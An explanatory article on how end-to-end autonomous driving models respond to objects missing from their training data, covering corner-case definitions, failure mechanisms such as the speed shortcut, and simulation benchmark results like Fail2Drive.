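# How end-to-end driving models behave when an object was absent from their training data

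## What does it mean for an object to be absent from the training data?

An end-to-end driving model is a neural network, or a chain of networks trained together, that turns sensor input, mostly camera images, into a planned path or directly into steering and braking. It learns how to respond to pedestrians, traffic cones and dogs from recordings of driving, not from hand-written rules. Because the recordings are finite, a car will sooner or later meet something in its path that they lacked or barely contained, such as a child running out, an escaped animal, or a plastic bag with unknown contents. The network still outputs a path, as it does for every frame. Whether that path is sensible depends partly on what was missing, and "absent from the training data" can mean several different things.

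### One network in place of a pipeline

The older design is modular. One component detects objects, another predicts where they will move, a third plans a path around them and a fourth carries out the plan. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, credits this division with giving each module a clear objective and making failures relatively easy to interpret. Its weakness is that information can be lost between modules, so the planner may receive a simplified list of objects that lacks something it needed. But if a modular car hits a deer, an engineer can check the list to see whether the detector reported one.

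End-to-end training gives up that guarantee. In an influential early system from the chip company NVIDIA, described in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) used a network of nine layers and about 250,000 adjustable weights to turn the image from one front camera into a steering command. They noted that the layers that recognise the road could not be cleanly separated from the layers that steer. Such models are usually called black boxes for this reason, since people can inspect the inputs and outputs but not the reasons for an output. The label fits many current models less well because they produce readable intermediate results, such as maps of occupied space. Guan and colleagues give a stronger form of the complaint, which is that engineers struggle to find where a failure arose when the whole stack is optimised jointly. For example, an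 intermediate map may show the deer even though the planned path runs through it.

### One step of imitation learning

Most of these models learn mainly by imitation. Training pushes their output towards what a human driver or an expert program did in the same situation. The following example uses invented numbers to show a single training step.

A car approaches a red light at 10 metres per second. The camera frame goes into the network, which puts out four points, one for each of the next four half-seconds: 5, 10, 15 and 20 metres ahead. The human who drove the car was braking and reached 5, 9, 12 and 14 metres. The gaps are 0, 1, 3 and 6 metres, and the mean of their squares gives the error E:

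E = (0 + 1 + 9 + 36) / 4 = 11.5

Backpropagation, the standard procedure for tracing an error back through a network, then yields for every weight w the rate at which E changes with w. The training program moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error:

new w = old w − η · ∂E/∂w

Here η is a small step size. If the rate for some weight is 2 and η is 0.001, a weight of 0.300 becomes 0.298. The process then repeats with the next frame. Bojarski and colleagues did this using a single number per frame, the inverse of the turning radius, instead of a path. They had about 72 hours of driving data.

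The training error has no term for a red light, so the model learns to respond to one only because the recorded drivers slowed down for it. An object that appears in no recording contributes nothing to the error, so training never adjusts the weights for it. The model's response to that object is a by-product of weights fitted to other scenes. The next section explains why that response so often goes wrong.

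An object can also be in the archive but left out of training. To teach lane following, Bojarski and colleagues kept only the frames in which the driver stayed in a lane and discarded lane changes and turns. *The Impact of Different Backbone Architecture on Autonomous Vehicle Dataset* (2023), a study of object detectors, dropped the animal category from its data because animals appeared so rarely. These choices were reasonable for their purpose, but the finished networks contain no record of what was removed.

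### Models that start from pretrained networks

Absence is harder to define for two newer families of models, because they do not start from scratch. A vision-language-action model (VLA) builds on a network that has already learned from images and text. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, write it as a = H(F(x)), where x is the input, F is the pretrained vision-language network, and H is a "head" that converts F's internal representation into an action a, often a series of waypoints. Some VLAs write out reasoning first. The model in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), for example, generates a chain of reasoning and a coarse path as text-like tokens, and a decoder then turns them into a smooth path that a car can follow.

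A world-action model (WAM) instead builds on a network pretrained to generate video, as in *DriveWAM* (2026). The hope is that a network that can continue a video of a street scene has learned something about how such scenes develop. The model doesn't have to generate video while driving. *SimWAM* (2026) uses the prediction of future frames only as a training signal, then supplements imitation with reinforcement learning, which rewards good driving directly.

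Developers adopt both families largely because they expect broad pretraining to help with the long tail, the many kinds of event that are rare individually but not collectively. The training data therefore has two parts, the pretraining data and the driving data. A VLA may have been pretrained on thousands of photographs of crocodiles without being trained on a single recording of a driver braking for one. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026), a benchmark that runs in the driving simulator CARLA, does not try to control for what was in the pretraining data, since tracing what a large pretrained model has seen is impractical. For these models, researchers can realistically check only whether an object was absent from the driving data.

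### What researchers have meant by a corner case

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if the process that generated the training data would never or almost never produce it. Driving researchers have an older term, "corner case", but have not agreed on what it covers. *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Bolte, Bär and colleagues, 2019) proposed the definition that later papers quote, a "non-predictable relevant object/class in relevant location". This definition excludes a plastic bag on the pavement but includes one in the lane if it is relevant, and whether it is relevant is often what one wants to find out.

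*Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the definition with examples on five levels, from broken camera pixels to whole scenarios. A bear in a residential street is an object-level example. A tree that a storm has thrown across a city street is a scene-level example, because it is a known object in the wrong place. A person who steps out from behind a parked construction trailer is a scenario-level example.

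Such lists follow human intuition about what is strange, and Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, object that intuition can miss what the data contain. One of their examples is the traffic jam, which earlier taxonomies count as an anomaly although the automated systems that BMW and Daimler sell operate exclusively in traffic jams. Their own definition refers only to the training set. A sensor reading x with label y is a corner case if and only if

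P(x, y) ≈ 0

where P is the distribution of the training data. They distinguish two types. In a semantic corner case, something new appears in one part of an otherwise ordinary image. In a co-variate corner case the content is familiar but the whole image is unusual, as in fog. It follows that adding the missing data ends the corner case. A crocodile is not a corner case in itself, only relative to a particular dataset.

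This seems the most useful of the published accounts, but it uses "≈" without defining a threshold, and because no two camera images are identical, the result depends on how one estimates the probability. It also covers only perception, where y is the name of an object. Schmidt and colleagues describe a pedestrian who jumps out from behind a car as risky but known, a problem of adapting behaviour. Breitenstein and colleagues classify nearly the same event as never observed. They can both be right, because the first group is classifying the pedestrian and the second is classifying the event. For a driving policy, the learned rule that assigns a path to each situation, the natural label is the path. A dataset may then contain many pedestrians and some hard stops but almost no examples of the two together.

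Rarity is also distinct from difficulty. *Exposing the Long-tail in Embodied Urban Navigation* (2026), which uses web videos of people and vehicles moving through cities, separately measures how often a pattern occurs and how large a model's planning error is on it. The average error is the sum of frequency times error over all patterns. A pattern that makes up one frame in 100,000 and has a hundred times the typical error therefore adds only about 0.1% to the average, so a model can have a good average and still fail completely on that pattern.

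### Four kinds of absence

The driving data may lack the category of an object in the road, its appearance, the situation in which it appears or the behaviour it requires. Published examples exist for each of these four gaps, although this grouping does not appear in the sources.

| What is missing | Example | Related example in Breitenstein and colleagues | Related scenario in Gerstenecker and colleagues |
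|---|---|---|---|
| Category | A crocodile | A bear in a residential street | An animal crosses in place of a pedestrian |
| Appearance | A child in a costume | A person with a wheeled walking frame | A stop sign with an altered texture |
| Situation | A familiar pedestrian standing directly ahead at speed | A fallen tree on a city street | Parked vehicles at unusual angles |
| Behaviour | An emergency stop | Heavy braking for a car that cuts in | Stopping and waiting when both lanes are blocked |

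The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Photographs of crocodiles can fill in a missing category, but they don't provide examples of braking. Missing situations are harder to identify. Schmidt and colleagues note that a known object in an odd place is a corner case only for a model whose response depends on location, which one cannot tell from the dataset alone. The training data may well lack all four kinds of information about a crocodile in the lane at 50 km/h, so a failure there would not reveal which absence caused it.

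A running child and a plastic bag have little in common, though both are casually called "rare objects". Children are in the data. nuScenes, a widely used public dataset recorded in Boston and Singapore, labels them separately from adults. A copy of its statistics, *data card nuScenes*, lists 2,066 boxes around children and 208,240 around adults, a ratio of about one to a hundred. (Boxes count appearances, so one child seen in ten frames makes ten boxes.) Animals have 787. *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023) cites an earlier count that found far more adults than children in three other collections of street images. These counts don't show where the child was. A child holding a parent's hand on the pavement adds one box, and so does a child sprinting between parked cars, but the second kind of scene is seldom recorded. The training data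 therefore probably includes children but lacks this situation and the emergency stop it requires.

A bag on the road is common litter, and how a driver responds depends on what is in it. An empty bag drifting across the lane needs little response, but a full one may hold rubble. Datasets offer little help with this distinction. nuScenes has a single category for debris, with 3,016 boxes, and *HazardNet* (2023), a project on detecting road debris, names as its two main difficulties that debris is rarely encountered and that its shapes are hard to classify. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) argues that any obstacle that impedes safe traffic in the car's path deserves attention, whatever its category. This works for a fallen wardrobe, but applying it to a bag requires already knowing whether the bag is an obstacle.

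The way researchers collect rare scenes can make this worse. *nuReasoning* (2026), a long-tail dataset, scores each clip by how the ego vehicle (the one whose driving is recorded) reacts, so a clip with an unusual object gets a low score if the vehicle does not react to it. This criterion is useful for finding hazards, but it would also tend to filter out clips in which a driver saw a harmless bag and rightly drove on. A model needs those clips too, to learn not to brake for harmless objects.

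### How to test for it

An open-loop test scores one planned path against a recorded scene. The next frame comes from the recording, whatever the model planned. In a closed-loop test, the model drives in a simulator, sees the results of its actions and plans again. Guan and colleagues point out that an open-loop test cannot show whether a model recovers from its own mistakes, can penalise a safe path merely for differing from the human's, and can reward a model that mostly extrapolates its current speed. Closed-loop simulation avoids these problems, but simulated images do not look like real camera images, and a model trained on real roads may fail for that reason alone.

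Neither format alone shows whether the object influenced the car. A car that slows near a pedestrian may be slowing for a bend beyond the pedestrian. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) frames the question as whether the pedestrian affected the plan. The tool for answering it is the counterfactual pair, two versions of one scene that differ only in whether the object is present.

Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *ReactBench-AD*, build such pairs from real recordings. They render a pedestrian or a car into the scene at the spot that the ego vehicle's front bumper reached between 0.5 and 2 seconds later, in the relevant camera views and past frames, and change no pixels except those of the object and its shadow. The model plans once for the original scene and once for the edited one, with the same random seed. They then score both plans in the edited scene:

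effect = score(plan with object visible) − score(plan without object visible)

The second term represents what would have happened if the model had ignored the object, so an effect of zero means that seeing the object did not improve that score. The inserted objects are ordinary people and cars, so the benchmark tests situations and behaviour absent from the training data, and its results are not evidence about unfamiliar objects such as crocodiles. Gerstenecker and colleagues instead pair each simulated route with another at the same place and with the same traffic, but with a familiar scenario in place of the new one. The comparison therefore measures the effect of novelty rather than the presence of an obstacle.

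Establishing that an object was absent requires knowing what the training data contained, which companies rarely disclose. NVIDIA's Alpamayo models are more open than most, with weights that outside researchers can run, but their training data is only partly documented. Theodoridis and colleagues could consult a model card listing a range of public datasets behind Alpamayo 1.5, but found no comparable information for its successor, Alpamayo 2, which was trained on roughly 115,000 hours of driving. A dataset's label can't establish absence either. NVIDIA publishes a subset of driving data under the name "ood" (out-of-distribution), and *OpenLongTail* (2026) uses that subset as additional training material, so its scenes are no longer absent from that model's training data.

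Researchers can therefore verify an object's absence only in controlled experiments, where they know the driving data and keep the test object out of it. Gerstenecker and colleagues forbid entrants to their benchmark to train on its routes, scenarios or objects. No such rule applies to commercial cars. If one brakes or fails to brake for a crocodile, an outsider cannot tell whether its model's training data included crocodiles.

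## Why would a trained model ignore a new object or react erratically?

A model's response to an object absent from its training data is a by-product of weights fitted to other scenes, so models trained on the same data can react in opposite ways. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained two driving models in CARLA on the same ten hours of recordings and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the frames. In dense traffic in an unfamiliar town, one model collided with other vehicles more often, while the other tended to stop even when there was no danger. Across twelve training runs, the success rate in dense traffic varied by up to 42%. Starting from weights pretrained on photographs reduced this only to 38%.

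So the same training recordings can lead a model to ignore a hazard or to brake for nothing. Four mechanisms could cause either failure: the model may revert to an average output, extrapolate with false confidence, treat the new object as a familiar one, or follow a shortcut. Some of these are supported by theorems and others by measurements, but few of the measurements come from driving models facing new objects.

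### Rare hazards barely change the training error

Suppose that one training frame in a million calls for an emergency stop, and that a model which ignores the hazard plans a path 20 metres too long. (These numbers are invented.) The squared error on that frame is 20² = 400 square metres, and its contribution to the average over all frames is

400 / 1,000,000 = 0.0004

Suppose one training frame in a million shows a hazard and the model's average error is near 1. An adjustment that reduces the error on ordinary driving by 0.1 per cent lowers the average by about 0.001. The average would still fall even if the same adjustment wiped out the model's response to the hazard. Training programs also usually update the weights after a small batch of frames, and with the batches of 120 that Codevilla and colleagues used, only about one batch in 8,300 would contain the hazard frame.

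This doesn't prove that the model will ignore the hazard, since a large network often has enough weights to fit rare frames as well.

Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) note in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* that driving logs seldom show a moving car that must brake for a stationary obstacle in its path, because human drivers typically avoid getting into that position. Collecting more hours may therefore add mostly ordinary driving. When Codevilla and colleagues compared models trained on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours, the 10-hour models did best in most conditions. They attribute this to variety growing more slowly than the amount of data. All their recordings came from one small simulated town, so the effect is probably weaker for a fleet that drives in many cities.

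### Reverting to the average

As an input becomes stranger, a network's output may drift towards a constant. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, observed this on eight datasets of images and text. The constant was often close to the best answer that a network could give without looking at the input at all, which they define as the value f that minimises

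(1/N) Σ L(f, yᵢ)

where y₁ to y_N are the correct answers in the training data and L is the training error. For squared error, this value is the mean answer.

Kang and colleagues explain a network's response to unfamiliar images by the strength of the signals inside it. Each layer multiplies its input by weights and adds constants called biases. An unfamiliar image tends not to match the patterns the weights pick out, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer and the biases dominate the output. They measured this shrinkage in image classifiers and proved a version of it for a simplified kind of network.

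For a driver, the average is to carry on. Suppose that in 95% of training frames the car is cruising and covers 40 metres in the next four seconds, and that in the other 5% it stands still. The mean answer is

0.95 × 40 + 0.05 × 0 = 38 metres

A model that reverted to this answer with an obstacle 20 metres ahead would drive through it at almost full speed. Training on absolute instead of squared error would be slightly worse, because the best constant is then the median. The median here is 40 metres, and the stopped frames don't affect it.

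The constant need not be reckless. In one experiment, Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict a reward of +1 for naming an image correctly, −4 for naming it wrongly and 0 for declining to answer. With ten possible names, picking any one of them blindly earns an average of

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5

so a network that reverts to the average rewards declines to answer. An ordinary classifier trained on the same images almost never declined, because declining was never the right answer in its training data. Imitation of everyday driving resembles the second case, since the recorded drivers seldom stop.

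It is a conjecture that planners revert in this way, because Kang and colleagues tested no driving model and left imitation learning to future work. Their strange inputs also differed from the training images across the whole picture, such as sketches instead of photographs, whereas a crocodile changes one patch of an otherwise ordinary street. It is more likely that the car's speed and the familiar rest of the scene would determine a planner's path, so the car would do roughly what it would have done on an empty road.

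Averaging can also fail when the obstacle is in the training data. Suppose that half the recorded drivers passed an obstacle 2 metres to the left and half 2 metres to the right. A model that always goes right has an average squared error of (0² + 4²) / 2 = 8. A model that goes straight ahead is always 2 metres off, so its average squared error is only 4. Training on squared error therefore favours driving into the obstacle, which no driver did. With absolute error, both swerves and every path between them have the same average error of 2 metres, so training doesn't discourage driving into the obstacle.

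Many newer planners avoid this problem by sampling. A diffusion model, for example, starts from random noise and refines it into one possible path, so it can represent both swerves without blending them. Theodoridis and colleagues list a diffusion component in SimWAM and ReCogDrive, two of the models they tested. But if the planner draws each new path independently, it could plan a left swerve in one frame and a right swerve in the next. That would look erratic, though this too is a conjecture about how these planners fail.

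### Confident answers and familiar categories

Older theory suggests that outputs can instead move away from the average. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied networks built from a common unit, the ReLU, which passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the possible inputs into finitely many regions and computes a straight-line function within each. Multiplying an input by ever larger numbers eventually moves it into a region that it never leaves. From there, the scores for the different classes grow at different rates, so the gap between them widens without limit.

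Take two classes with scores 2α and α. The usual formula for turning scores into confidence gives the first class

e^(2α) / (e^(2α) + e^α) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α))

which is 0.73 at α = 1 and 0.99995 at α = 10. The network is almost certain, although the input has only moved further from anything in training. Hein and colleagues proved that this happens in almost every direction, under a mild condition on the weights. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) adds a proof that the outputs of large, simple ReLU networks approach straight lines along any direction from the origin. In a planner, that would mean ever longer or sharper paths, which is closer to erratic driving than to carrying on.

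Neither proof establishes how a driving model will behave on a road. Pixel values have a maximum, so a camera image cannot be arbitrarily far from the training data, and Hein and colleagues say that their theorem does not apply directly to images. Their measurements are more relevant. A network trained to sort small photographs into ten classes of animals and vehicles had an average confidence of 95% on new photographs of those classes and 80% on photographs of house numbers. This drop fits the later work by Kang and colleagues better than the two papers' titles suggest, although 80% is still far above the 10% of an even guess.

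The network also had to assign the house numbers to one of its ten classes, because it could produce no other output. A planner without named classes may similarly treat a new object like a known one if the two produce similar internal signals. The car might not respond to a crocodile that resembles a strip of torn tyre, but might stop hard for one that resembles a crouching person. If the resemblance changes as the car approaches and the viewing angle shifts, the plan could switch between ignoring the crocodile and stopping for it.

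There is little direct evidence for this in driving. Codevilla and colleagues observed that their trained driving system reacted better to vehicles whose model and colour were more common in training, but they give no figures. Kang and colleagues found a clearer case outside driving. A network that estimated people's ages from photographs gave higher ages when the researchers added speckled noise, perhaps because it had learned to treat rough texture as a sign of wrinkles. Its estimates moved away from the average age instead of reverting to it.

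New objects in familiar streets may be an especially hard case. Hein and colleagues also trained networks to be unsure about artificial noise images, which cut the networks' average confidence on images of house numbers from 80% to 26%. But average confidence stayed at 76% on photographs of unfamiliar kinds of object in the same style as the training set. An ordinary street with one odd object in it looks more like the second test.

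### Following the car's own speed

The best-measured mechanism in driving models is the shortcut, a cue that predicts the right action in the training data without being the reason for it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network whose camera image includes the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on, and it will match the recordings almost perfectly. On the road, the light stays off until the network brakes, so the network has no cue to start braking. A network trained with the dashboard covered has less information but drives better, because it can't rely on the light.

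Past actions provide a subtler cue of the same kind. Suppose a driver sees a pedestrian and brakes for three seconds, and the camera takes ten frames per second. A rule that repeats the previous action gets 29 of the 30 braking frames right and misses only the first, in which the driver responded to the pedestrian. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem and describes it as a widespread form of causal confusion.

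An earlier experiment in the video game GTA V, whose results de Haan and colleagues reproduce, compared two driving models that were identical except that one also received the car's past positions. That model predicted held-out recordings better but drove worse. It averaged 6.5 collisions, against 3.4 for the other model, and needed more than twice as many interventions. The collision counts varied widely (±5.7 for the 6.5 average), so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size.

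Codevilla and colleagues found the same pattern in stopped cars and named it the inertia problem. In recordings, a stationary car usually remains stationary in the next frame, and their models learned to stay stopped. With more training data, a larger share of episodes failed because the car stood still for at least eight seconds before time ran out. Training the network to also estimate the car's speed from the image reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. A moving car with the same problem keeps driving towards whatever is ahead.

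Later work showed how far speed alone could go on a standard test. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, found that 73.9% of nuScenes consists of driving straight ahead. They built a small network that received the car's speed, acceleration, turning rate and route command but no camera images. Its average planning error over three seconds was 0.35 metres, about the same as the 0.37 metres of VAD, a well-known planner that uses cameras. They then tampered with the inputs to VAD itself:

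| Input to VAD | Average planning error |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.37 m |
| All camera images blank | 0.46 m |
| Speed halved | 3.19 m |
| Speed set to 100 m/s | 208 m |

The last two rows are weaker evidence against the model than they appear, because a planner should respond to its speed. A car going half as fast will be in a different place three seconds later. The blank-image result is stronger evidence, since VAD detected nothing without the images and its plans barely changed. However, these are open-loop scores on mostly easy roads, where speed predicts most of a car's motion over the next three seconds. Blanking the images also raised the rate of planned collisions from 0.33% to 0.54%, so the cameras contributed something that the average error does not show.

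Developers have not removed the cue since then. All six models that Theodoridis and colleagues tested receive the car's past motion, its current speed and acceleration, or both. There is a good reason for this. Three of the six use a single frame from one camera, and a still image does not show how fast the car is moving. (It doesn't directly show how fast a pedestrian is moving either.)

The habit also appears in recent models. *DriveMA* (2026) describes three cases where a planner called RAP tends to stay nearly still at a green light after being stopped, although the developers of a competing model selected these examples. *Speed in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports a more systematic test of vision-language models. When the researchers supplied a false speed along with driving images, the models judged current and future speed worse than a random baseline. They evidently relied on the number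 without checking it against the images. In an experiment discussed later, Cercola and colleagues found that speed history also dominates the planned speed of Alpamayo 1.5.

### Why the speed shortcut persists

Researchers disagree about the cause, and each explanation implies a different fix. Li and colleagues put much of the blame on datasets full of straight driving and on scores that reward it. Tang, Feng and colleagues, in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, blame the architecture. Many planners mix the car's speed into their internal map of the surroundings early on, which lets the planning part choose a path without using the scene. Their alternative has two branches, one of which builds its map without the speed, and combines them at a later stage.

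A third view is that the training objective is at fault. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes a set-up in which a network can reproduce part of the correct output exactly by copying its input. Copying is then the exact solution to the imitation problem, and "no amount of data removes" it. This argument applies to that set-up, but not necessarily to every planner. The paper also notes that some researchers reject causal confusion as the explanation and instead blame feedback, in which a model's small errors lead it into situations that are absent from the recordings.

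The evidence does not single out one of these causes. Inertia failures grew with more data, which is evidence against collecting more of the same driving. Recordings chosen for sudden braking, where the rule "keep going" is wrong, might still help. Removing the speed input would end that shortcut, but the planner needs to know its speed to judge a stop.

### Reacting to objects that should not matter

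Shortcuts can also produce unnecessary reactions. If recorded drivers often slowed near a certain kind of building, a model may learn to slow for the building. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, devised an audit that looks for such dependencies in a finished planner. It blanks the planner's internal record of one detected object, plans again, and measures how far the path moves:

rᵢ = ‖ plan with all objects − plan without object i ‖

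A separate score rates whether the object could physically affect the car, based on its position relative to the lane, the time to a possible collision, the type of object and the detector's confidence. If an object strongly influences the plan but has a low physical score, the audit flags it as a suspected shortcut. To test the audit, Guo and colleagues simulated a planner with planted habits, such as braking for mailboxes. The audit found 89% of the planted habits, and 95% of the dependencies it flagged were planted ones.

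They then audited SparseDrive, a public planner, on 81 nuScenes frames containing 4,016 detected objects. Relevant objects had 9.5 times as much influence on average as irrelevant ones, so the planner mostly responded to the right objects. But the most influential irrelevant object in each frame shifted the plan by 4.8% on average, about the same as the 4.6% for an average relevant object. This compares a maximum with a mean, and with about 50 objects in each frame, the largest of many small effects will look big partly because it was picked for being the largest.

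The physical score may also misjudge some objects. A van parked beside the lane would score low because it is stationary and outside the car's path, but a careful driver may slow down in case a child steps out from behind it. Some of the suspected shortcuts may therefore be reasonable caution. The audit covers only objects that the detector reports. It can reveal that a planner brakes for a harmless mailbox, but it can't test the effect of a crocodile that the detector misses, because there is no internal record to blank.

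These dependencies would not have shown up in ordinary test scores. When Guo and colleagues suppressed the suspect objects, the average planning error rose only from 0.89 to 0.96 metres.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

The mechanisms make different predictions about what happens when an experimenter changes one part of the scene.

| Mechanism | Expected reaction to a new object | What would point to it | Standing for driving models |
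|---|---|---|---|
| Reverting to the average | Ignoring it | The plan moves towards a typical one as the image gets stranger | Conjecture; measured in image and text models, partly proved for simplified networks |
| False confidence | Erratic, with no sign of doubt | Confidence stays high while the plan is wrong | Conjecture; proved for unbounded inputs, measured in image classifiers |
| Nearest known category | Ignoring or braking, depending on resemblance | The reaction changes with shape or colour at the same position | Observed for familiar vehicles in simulation; conjecture for new objects |
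| Own-speed shortcut | Ignoring it when moving | The plan follows a false speed and barely changes with the scene | Measured |
| Roadside shortcut | Braking or swerving for something harmless | The plan changes when an irrelevant object disappears | Measured in one planner |

A single crash usually fits several explanations. A car that drives into a crocodile may have reverted to cruising, treated the animal as a piece of tyre, or set its next speed from its current one. Replacing the crocodile with a pedestrian at the same place and speed narrows the possibilities. If the car hits both, novelty isn't needed to explain the failure, and the speed shortcut becomes a likely explanation. If it stops for the pedestrian but hits the crocodile, speed alone can't explain the crash. Fail2Drive's paired routes allow this kind of comparison.

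## What do models do in simulation when the obstacle is new?

In a simulator, researchers can be sure that an object was absent from the driving data. CARLA's standard releases include only a small set of pedestrians, vehicles and roadworks props, so if someone later adds a crocodile, no earlier recording can contain one. Gerstenecker and colleagues used this to build Fail2Drive, published in April 2026.

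### How Fail2Drive measures the effect of novelty

The benchmark has 200 short routes, averaging 219 metres, in a large simulated town with residential streets, industrial districts and country roads. The routes come in 100 pairs, each with one familiar route and one new one. The new routes use 17 scenario classes that standard CARLA lacks.

Each route gets a driving score, which is the share of the route that the car completes, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction such as a collision. A route counts as a success only if the car finishes it in time without an infraction. The benchmark's main score is the harmonic mean of the average driving score D and the success rate S:

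score = 2 · D · S / (D + S)

The harmonic mean of driving score and success rate is closer to the lower of the two, and it is zero for a model that never succeeds, even if its driving score is high. SimLingo, a VLA with one front camera, had a driving score of 71.7 and a success rate of 55.0% on the new routes, which gives a harmonic mean of 62.2.

Gerstenecker and colleagues tested seven learned models and ran each route with three random seeds. The lidar in the table below is a laser scanner that measures distances.

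| Model | Input | Success on familiar routes | Success on new routes | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | −19.7% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | −24.0% |
| Orion (VLA) | Six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | −11.5% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | −19.8% |
| SimLingo (VLA) | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | −30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | −22.2% |
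| PlanT 2.0 | Exact object positions from the simulator | 85.0% | 58.0% | −31.8% |

The relative changes average −22.8%. In absolute terms, the mean success rate fell from 63% to 48%. The combined score fell less, by 16.3%.

Relative changes are not very informative for weak models, because their scores are already low. UniAD's score on one group of new routes rose by 84%, but only to 13.0 out of 100. Gerstenecker and colleagues therefore confine their closer analysis to the four models that scored above 70 on the familiar routes: HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0. How much these models' scores changed depended heavily on the type of scenario. The last column shows their average change in the combined score.

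| What the new scenario requires | Examples | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour that the training data lacked | A completely blocked road; people walking in the lane | −53.6% |
| Steering around an altered obstacle | Unfamiliar objects in the lane; incomplete roadworks | −33.6% |
| Braking or yielding for an altered object | An animal crossing; a car ahead without brake lights | −7.2% |
| No reaction | Roadworks beside the lane; a picture of a child on a bus stop | −4.4% |

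The size of the overall drop therefore depends on the benchmark's mix of scenarios. It would have been larger with more blocked roads and smaller with more animals.

### Obstacles in the lane

The four models already had difficulty steering around obstacles in the familiar versions, where they scored between about 56 and 68. When the obstacle was an unfamiliar object or arrangement of objects, HiP-AD scored 11.4, PlanT 11.7, SimLingo 11.9 and TransFuser++ 22.8. These obstacles were not hard to see. In one published example, the lidar data clearly outline the obstacle, but TransFuser++ detects no object there. Many of the new objects also came from the same source as CARLA's own, so an unusual visual style is unlikely to explain the failures.

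The altered roadworks are more informative because they show which cue each model relied on. A standard CARLA construction site has a large warning sign and a set of cones. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the sign, TransFuser++'s score fell from 33.2 to zero, while SimLingo's fell only from 75.7 to 56.1. PlanT depended on the cones. It scored 100 on the complete site and zero when only the sign was left, although it receives the exact position of every object. TransFuser++ and PlanT had evidently used the sign and the cones, respectively, as shortcuts and had not learned to change lanes because something was in the way.

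These comparisons are based on few runs. An average class has about six pairs, so each model drove roughly 18 runs per class on the new routes, and fewer for any single variant such as the missing sign. PlanT's fall from 100 to zero is hard to attribute to chance, but TransFuser++ started from a low score, so chance is harder to rule out in its case.

When a parked car sat at an odd angle, TransFuser++ and HiP-AD often predicted the angle that CARLA normally uses instead of the real one. Even with this error, they sometimes drove around the car successfully.

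### Roads with no way through

The models did worst in scenarios that required behavior CARLA's training scenarios do not demonstrate. Every obstacle in the training scenarios can be passed, but in one class of these scenarios, trucks, vans or hay bales block the whole road, and the car must stop and wait 60 seconds until the simulator removes them. PlanT's score fell by 69.5%. TransFuser++ had the smallest drop, 26.7%, but it too failed to stop reliably. In one run, it correctly detected a vehicle across the road and still planned to continue at full speed.

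In another class, a wall stands across the road, and in four cases out of five it carries a full-size photograph of a road. All the models' scores fell from around 100 to zero. SimLingo planned its path along the road in the photograph and identified a car in it. A human driver might also be fooled for a moment, so the failure is more understandable in a camera-only model than in TransFuser++, whose lidar measures the distance to the wall regardless of what is printed on it.

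In the third case, a small group of people walks along the lane ahead of the car. SimLingo's score dropped from 98.5 to 19.7, and it collided in 87% of cases. SimLingo can also describe its driving in words, and here it often described a car or cyclist that did not exist. It planned to slow down, as a driver would behind a slow vehicle, but not enough. Other models also drove too close to the pedestrians and hit them when the group paused. HiP-AD sometimes tried to overtake, with mixed success.

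The comparison is weaker for these three classes than for the rest. Standard CARLA has no equivalent of a blocked road, so each one is compared with the same road left empty. The drop in performance therefore combines the effect of novelty with the difficulty of stopping for any obstacle, and does not show that the same model would have stopped for a blockage made of familiar objects.

Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, ran a test in November that comes close to the missing comparison. Using Fail2Drive's software, they placed an ordinary parked car on each side of a road and moved the cars closer together until they blocked it. At the four narrowest settings, the gap was too small to pass safely. Each model drove each of these settings three times. TransFuser++ stopped in all 12 runs and HiP-AD in 11. SimLingo hit the parked cars in all 12. Of the three trained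 versions of PlanT they tested, one stopped in three runs and the other two never stopped.

Gerstenecker and colleagues conclude from their results that current models lack fallback behaviour. That seems right for SimLingo and PlanT, but too broad for TransFuser++ and HiP-AD, which can stop when parked cars close the road. These two models may have failed on Fail2Drive more because of how the blockage looked or was arranged than because they lack a fallback. The two set-ups differ in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

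### When the score rewards driving through

The parked-car experiment also exposed a fault in the driving score. On the four narrowest settings, SimLingo averaged 52.2 despite hitting the cars every time. The models that always stopped averaged between 37.8 and 40.6. A car that pushes through completes more of its route, and the extra distance can outweigh the collision penalty. Failing to stop doesn't always lead to a higher score, since BridgeDrive also never stopped and averaged only 36.1.

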